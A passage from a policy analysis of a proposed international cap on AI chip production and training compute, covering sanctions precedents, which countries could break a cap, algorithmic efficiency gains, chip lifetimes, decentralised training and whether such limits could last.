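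A joint request from the United States and China would remove one reason for allies to resist, fear of Chinese retaliation. In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. China would have to exempt the cap from these decrees, or ASML could be punished there for obeying the United States.

The objection about sovereignty would remain, and might grow if two superpowers set the terms together. The MIRI draft's American-Chinese council could admit other states with leverage over AI. Giving the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea seats would slow its decisions, but their cooperation would probably be worth the delay.

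### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade these goods with.

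Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped them convert their factories. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every other country in the United Nations. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were central to this success because countries believed that members would use them.

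Substitutes also made the treaty much easier to accept. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, often at a profit, and people still had refrigerators. Any substitute that satisfied buyers of AI chips would defeat the purpose of the cap. A chip agreement could copy the trade ban and the fund, but each member would give up more by joining.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The MIRI team presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, but the examples are not very encouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept building more despite sanctions. The MIRI team concedes that the penalties weren't enough. One reason is that most of North Korea's trade was with China, which enforced the sanctions unevenly because it didn't want its neighbour to collapse.

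Sanctions achieved more with Iran for a time. Restrictions on its oil sales and banks helped produce the 2015 deal that limited its uranium enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, after which Iran enriched far beyond the agreed limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sanctions therefore helped restrain Iran for a few years, as long as it could expect relief in return.

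The treaty's less well-known successes are closer to the case of chips. South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan did so in 1988, both under pressure from the United States, which protected them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that do face sanctions mostly have little to lose, so sanctions look less effective than they are.

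By that reasoning, sanctions would deter most countries that could build a serious chip industry, because all of them depend on trade. Sanctions would have less effect on isolated countries, but those are the least able to make chips. The greater danger would be a dispute in which the United States or China protected a friendly country that was cheating.

### The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986

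The closest precedent within the chip industry is the 1986 US-Japan agreement, which was meant to stop Japanese companies from selling memory chips below cost. The US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese maker, based on that company's costs, and Japan promised to monitor the prices of its exports to other countries. In early 1987 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, pressed companies to cut memory output. That April the US still put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, saying Japan had not kept its promises.

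Memory prices normally fall every year, but in 1988 they rose and computer makers faced a serious shortage. *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996), by the economist Kenneth Flamm, found that after the agreement, memory cost more in the United States and Europe than in Japan. The price floors and output cuts contributed, as did recovering demand and chipmakers' switch to a new generation of chips. Still, Japanese companies earned large profits from the restriction, which their American rivals had asked for.

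Higher prices also helped South Korea, which the agreement didn't cover. Samsung had entered the memory business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and it lost money for several years. The shortage brought it large profits, which it invested in new fabs, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest maker of DRAM. Its owners were willing to accept losses, so it might have succeeded without the agreement, but probably not as quickly.

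Most American companies had already left the DRAM business by 1986, and the agreement did not bring them back. According to Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), American computer makers organised against the agreement's price floors, and the 1991 renewal dropped them. In 1988 a panel at GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, ruled that Japan's controls on exports to third countries broke trade rules. Governments that capped AI chips would probably have to rely on the national security exception to those rules.

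A cap would create the same opportunity for newcomers. If the price of AI chips doubled or tripled, any country outside the agreement could profit even from an inefficient fab. The main difference is that Samsung could buy machines freely in the 1980s, while a newcomer today would need machines from ASML. A production cap should therefore come with limits on who can buy chipmaking equipment.

### Which countries could break a cap

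Suppose a serious breach means making 10% more than the cap allows, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year. With chips like the B200, this would take about 4,400 wafers and 900,000 memory stacks a month. The processors would need only about two EUV machines, and the memory a little more EUV capacity. The dates in the table are rough estimates for a country that decided to break the cap in January 2027.

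| Country | What it has | Serious breach possible | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | fabs, packaging, foreign-owned memory plants | within months | no memory from foreign companies |
| South Korea | fabs, memory and packaging | 1–2 years | no ASML parts or service |
| Japan | new fabs from 2027–28, some memory | 2029–31 | no ASML parts, too little packaging |
| India or a Gulf state, with ASML's help | money, little chipmaking | 2032–35 | no machines or experienced staff |
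| India or a Gulf state, without ASML's help | money, little chipmaking | 2040 or later | no EUV machines |

Taiwan could break the cap soonest, by refusing to cut production. But foreign companies control its supply of high-bandwidth memory, including what the American company Micron makes in Taiwan. If South Korean and American companies kept to the memory limit, TSMC would have processors it couldn't finish. Designs that use ordinary memory would avoid this problem but perform somewhat worse.

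South Korea is the country to worry about most, because Samsung can carry out every major step of production by itself, and South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions already design AI chips for Samsung's fabs. South Korea seems unlikely to break the limit openly, though, because ASML could cut off its supply of parts and it relies on the United States for its defence. It would more likely bargain hard for a large quota, or be slow to investigate its own companies.

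The Netherlands can't make AI chips, but it could help another country make them. A newcomer would have to build a fab and develop or buy a process to run in it. If ASML and its main suppliers respected the cap, it would also have to reproduce EUV lithography, which China has been trying to do for years with far more engineers than any Gulf state has.

Real Instituto Elcano expects countries left out of the American-led chip alliance, including India and several in South-East Asia, to turn to Chinese hardware. A joint US-China cap would close off that source to outsiders as long as China kept to it. The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to non-members would then apply to Huawei as well as Nvidia.

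Countries outside the agreement could break a training limit much more easily. Any country with 320 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, and many already have far more. Sanctions on machines and new chips would come too late to prevent that, so governments would have to persuade these countries to join and declare the chips they own.

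## Whether a limit on hardware could last

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed number of chips can do more each year. A limit on hardware therefore weakens over time even if nobody cheats. Governments could slow this by also restricting AI research, but research is much harder to check than chip production.

### What a fixed stock of chips can do

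Effective compute is the number of chips in use multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that developers use to train models on them. Suppose a fraction d of the chips fails each year without replacement, while efficiency grows by a factor a. Each year, effective compute changes by a factor of

a × (1 − d).

If efficiency triples and a fifth of the chips fail each year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 a year, or about 80-fold in five years, even with no new chips. To keep it level, governments would have to retire two-thirds of the world's AI chips every year.

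If a production cap allowed just enough new chips to replace those that fail, the stock would stay constant and effective compute would grow by the full factor a each year. It would increase tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln a years, which is 2.1 years if a is 3 and 1.3 years if a is 6.

### How fast training methods improve

The usual figure of about 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho, which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had doubled every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct that total from individual inventions but could explain a gain of only about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

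The estimate of about 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe, to see how much capability extra compute buys. Any further improvement in newer models counts as efficiency. At the frontier this came to 0.297 points a year, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, so

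a = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which Llama family sets the value of compute, and the full range is 1 to 50.

On the same scale, the best models have improved by 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that they would still improve by about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed, which suggests that a freeze would slow progress by roughly a little under half. A freeze would remove only the gains from growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

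Estimates are much higher for how fast developers catch up with models that already exist. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least compute used to reach each benchmark score fell over time. The median rate of decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is reliable. The post's final estimate is 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200. A critic in the comments thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catching up.

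Catching up is easier because developers can copy known methods and train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. The article gives a guess that overall efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

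The table shows what each estimate would imply if it held. The last column gives the time until a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, could match Grok 4, which took about 500 times as much compute to train.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Yearly growth if 20% of chips fail | Tenfold growth with constant stock | 10²⁴ FLOP run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7-fold | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
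| 3 | 2024 analysis | 2.4-fold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.8-fold | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 13-fold | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 48-fold | 7 months | 1.5 years |

The two catch-up rates matter mainly for the last column. A permitted run could use distillation to approach the best existing models, but it couldn't copy a model that nobody had trained. For progress beyond today's best models, 3 to 6 is a more sensible range.

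### Do efficiency gains need more chips?

All these estimates come from a period when developers had more computing power each year. If finding better methods depends on that growth, a cap would slow that progress too.

Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on using more chips. They trained small models with and without various inventions, and the inventions they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. But the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as models got better. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 training runs, 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and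 data, which also helps more at larger scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may therefore have come from developers using more chips, which increased the gains from these two older ideas.

They extrapolated a long way, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also left out gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the largest source of progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment comparing old and new data and model designs, in which data also accounted for more of the improvement than model design did. Cleaning and selecting data doesn't obviously require a growing supply of chips.

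*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing went into the paper that introduced each one. Half of the inventions would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a little over a day. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow efficiency gains dramatically.

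His count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Computing requirements are also rising, and on current trends the median invention of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers with less computing power would choose their experiments more carefully.

The two papers are compatible. Researchers can often find an idea with a few chips, but they may need thousands to learn whether it works at scale, and even more to get its full benefit. A production cap would still leave them millions of chips. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the large tests and the large models that benefit most from these ideas, so it should slow efficiency gains much more than a production cap would.

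It is also unclear whether more researchers, or AI systems doing research, could make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on spending and staff at four AI companies. On a scale where values above 1 mean easy substitution, one statistical model gave 2.6. The other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, gave roughly zero. The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 data points and the share of computing that goes to research is a guess. Even if the second is right, a constant stock of chips would let research continue at its old pace, because the largest AI models would have stopped growing too.

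A reasonable guess is that efficiency would still grow two- to fourfold a year under a production cap, and perhaps 1.5- to 2.5-fold under a strict training limit that governments enforced.

### How long AI chips last

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 provides some of the best public data on chip failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faulty high-bandwidth memory 72 times. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9%. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because operators can repair or restart some faulty chips, though it may rise as chips age.

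Companies assume shorter lives for servers in their accounts, mostly because of obsolescence, which would matter much less under a halt. Amazon writes off many of its servers over five years, Meta over five and a half, and Microsoft and Alphabet over six.

The 20% annual failure rate used above is therefore probably too high. At that rate, 53 million H100-equivalents would shrink to 17 million after five years without production. At 9%, 33 million would be left. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects wear to shrink the stock in countries outside an agreement, and it will, but better training methods would more than make up for the loss at any plausible failure rate.

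### Older processes, scattered sites and other hardware

A country that lost access to leading-edge fabs could make AI chips on older processes, but the chips would use more energy and could cost more to make. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated that, for chips with equal numbers of transistors, a 7 nm chip uses about 1.25 times as much energy as a 5 nm chip, a 16 nm chip three times as much and a 28 nm chip twelve times as much. They also estimated that the 7 nm chip costs about the same to make as the 5 nm chip, and the 28 nm chip about twice as much.

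A 10²⁴ FLOP training run lasting ninety days needs 320 H100s, which would draw about 0.5 megawatts if they were as power-efficient as Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. The same run on 28 nm chips would take 6 megawatts, still below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can usually recognise a data centre. Even if each 28 nm wafer provided a thirtieth of the computing power of an Nvidia B200 wafer, 155 wafers would supply enough chips for the run. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts that many in about six hours.

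Old fabs would need to process 1.3 million wafers a month to replace the world's 2026 output of AI chips, and a 10²⁷ FLOP training run on their chips would draw 6 gigawatts. They could therefore undermine a low limit on training runs, but not a cap on total computing power.

Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. Normally, chips exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in tests. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing.

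Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the MIRI draft's limit. At the same efficiency, about 24 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days. No site would be large enough to need declaring under the draft, though the run would break the limit if it went even slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP. Decentralised training is harder to use for the largest models because each site must hold a full copy of the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments may want to prohibit research on decentralised training because it could defeat inspections.

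Unusual designs are less of a problem for a well-written cap. The American company Cerebras makes a wafer-sized processor without high-bandwidth memory, but a threshold for computing power would cover it, and TSMC still makes its wafers. A new approach to AI that needed little computing would be a much bigger problem, because no limit on chips would help. Nobody can rule this out, but decades of research on alternatives have produced nothing to rival large neural networks.

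### Leaving the agreement

A government that withdrew from the agreement could restart AI chip production quickly if its fabs had stayed busy with other products. The processor takes about three months to make, and packaging and memory production would also have to restart. The estimates below assume the country still has access to foreign parts and materials. The last row is MIRI's estimate, and the others are rough guesses.

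| State of the fabs | First new AI chips | Close to former output |
|---|---|---|
| Making phone and PC chips | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Idle, with machines maintained and staff kept on | 6–9 months | 1–2 years |
| Closed for five years or more | 2–3 years | 3–6 years |
| Dismantled, along with their suppliers | – | a decade or more |

Renesas's recovery from the March 2011 earthquake in Japan gives some idea of how quickly an idle fab can restart. The earthquake badly damaged the company's plant at Naka, which made chips for cars. With help from thousands of workers sent by customers and suppliers, Renesas resumed production in June and restored its earlier supply by the end of September. A leading-edge fab is more complicated, but an orderly shutdown wouldn't damage its machines as the earthquake did.

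Lost skills could add years to restarting advanced chip production. American weapons laboratories stopped making Fogbank, a classified material, around 1989. When officials needed it again in 2000, most of the people who had made it were gone and few records remained. Relearning the process took most of the decade. Chip engineers who moved to other work would forget details too, and their suppliers might close.

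A cap on AI chips alone would cause little of this loss, because engineers would still use the same processes for phone chips. Skills in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would fade faster. Only closing leading-edge fabs would delay a restart by much, and that would deprive the world of many products besides AI chips.

The MIRI draft would require a departing country to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for superintelligence. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and doesn't make a country give up its reactors. A government leaving to build advanced AI would be unlikely to hand over the chips it needed. Other members could enforce the clause only by threatening sanctions or force, which would be very dangerous if the departing country were the United States or China.

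### Would progress jump when a cap ended?

A common objection to pausing AI, which the AI researcher Nora Belrose made in a 2023 essay, is that hardware and methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. Such a leap would be more dangerous than steady progress because people would have less time to find and fix problems at each stage.

The objection is strongest against a compute cap. Suppose governments limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP from 2027 but let chip production continue, then lifted the limit at the end of 2030. On the earlier projection, someone using 1% of the world's chips for ninety days could immediately do a training run 66,000 times larger than the limit had allowed. If governments had also held chip production at 33 million H100-equivalents a year, the run could be 5,700 times larger. The first figure is probably several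 times too high, because electricity would limit growth, but the jump would still be much smaller with a production cap.

A production cap alone would leave much less pent-up progress, because companies would go on training larger models with the chips they had, and better methods would show up in new models each year. When the cap ended, chip output could grow only as fast as fabs, memory and packaging allowed. Some of the lost growth might never return, as with hard drives after the Thai floods of 2011.

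Governments could also lift a training limit gradually. If they doubled it every six months, a 5,700-fold increase would take a little over six years, and they could stop if a new model proved dangerous. This would work only if governments ended the agreement together. If it collapsed in a dispute, each side would rush to use its chips before the other, and the objection would be right. A compute cap that is likely to collapse could be worse than none, especially if governments haven't limited chip production too.

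### What a permanent limit would need

If efficiency triples every year, a training limit must fall by two-thirds each year to hold capability at the same level. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years, which a single Nvidia gaming card could do in little more than a day. Efficiency may not keep tripling for that long, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that if it did, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It says that nobody could probably monitor those computers and that it would be wrong to try.

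Under the draft, officials could change thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the American-Chinese council objected. This would help the agreement respond to a sudden discovery like the Transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of ordinary progress, but only while the required threshold was still high enough to enforce.

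A lasting limit therefore has to slow research as well. With no new chips and 20% failing each year, effective compute stops growing only if efficiency improves by less than 25% a year:

a < 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a 90% cut would reduce a yearly tripling to a yearly gain of about 12%, and effective compute would slowly shrink. But ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the same cut would leave a yearly gain of about 40%, and effective compute would keep growing by 13% a year.

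Checking a research ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including paid whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated reviews of computer code. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that permitted methods can't explain. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, which would make checking easier. But Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s, and a cluster that size was enough for half of the inventions Barnett studied. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and hide than human experts.

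Such a ban would also have to cover work on training data, or developers could keep improving their models that way. Much of this work resembles ordinary software engineering, so the ban would either have large gaps or restrict a lot of harmless research. The draft accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea but considers it necessary here.

Proponents of a halt expect it to last for decades if necessary. They would want researchers to spend years working out how to control advanced AI, and experts to agree that the methods work, before lifting it. Governments would have to maintain the limits through many changes of leadership, while companies and militaries could see what they were giving up. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

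The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, so agreements can survive for decades. But it limits a technology whose basic requirements, enriched uranium or plutonium, have barely changed. Members of an AI agreement would have to keep accepting tighter limits just to maintain the same effect. A production cap with no limits on research might remain useful for five to ten years, and only as a way to slow AI.
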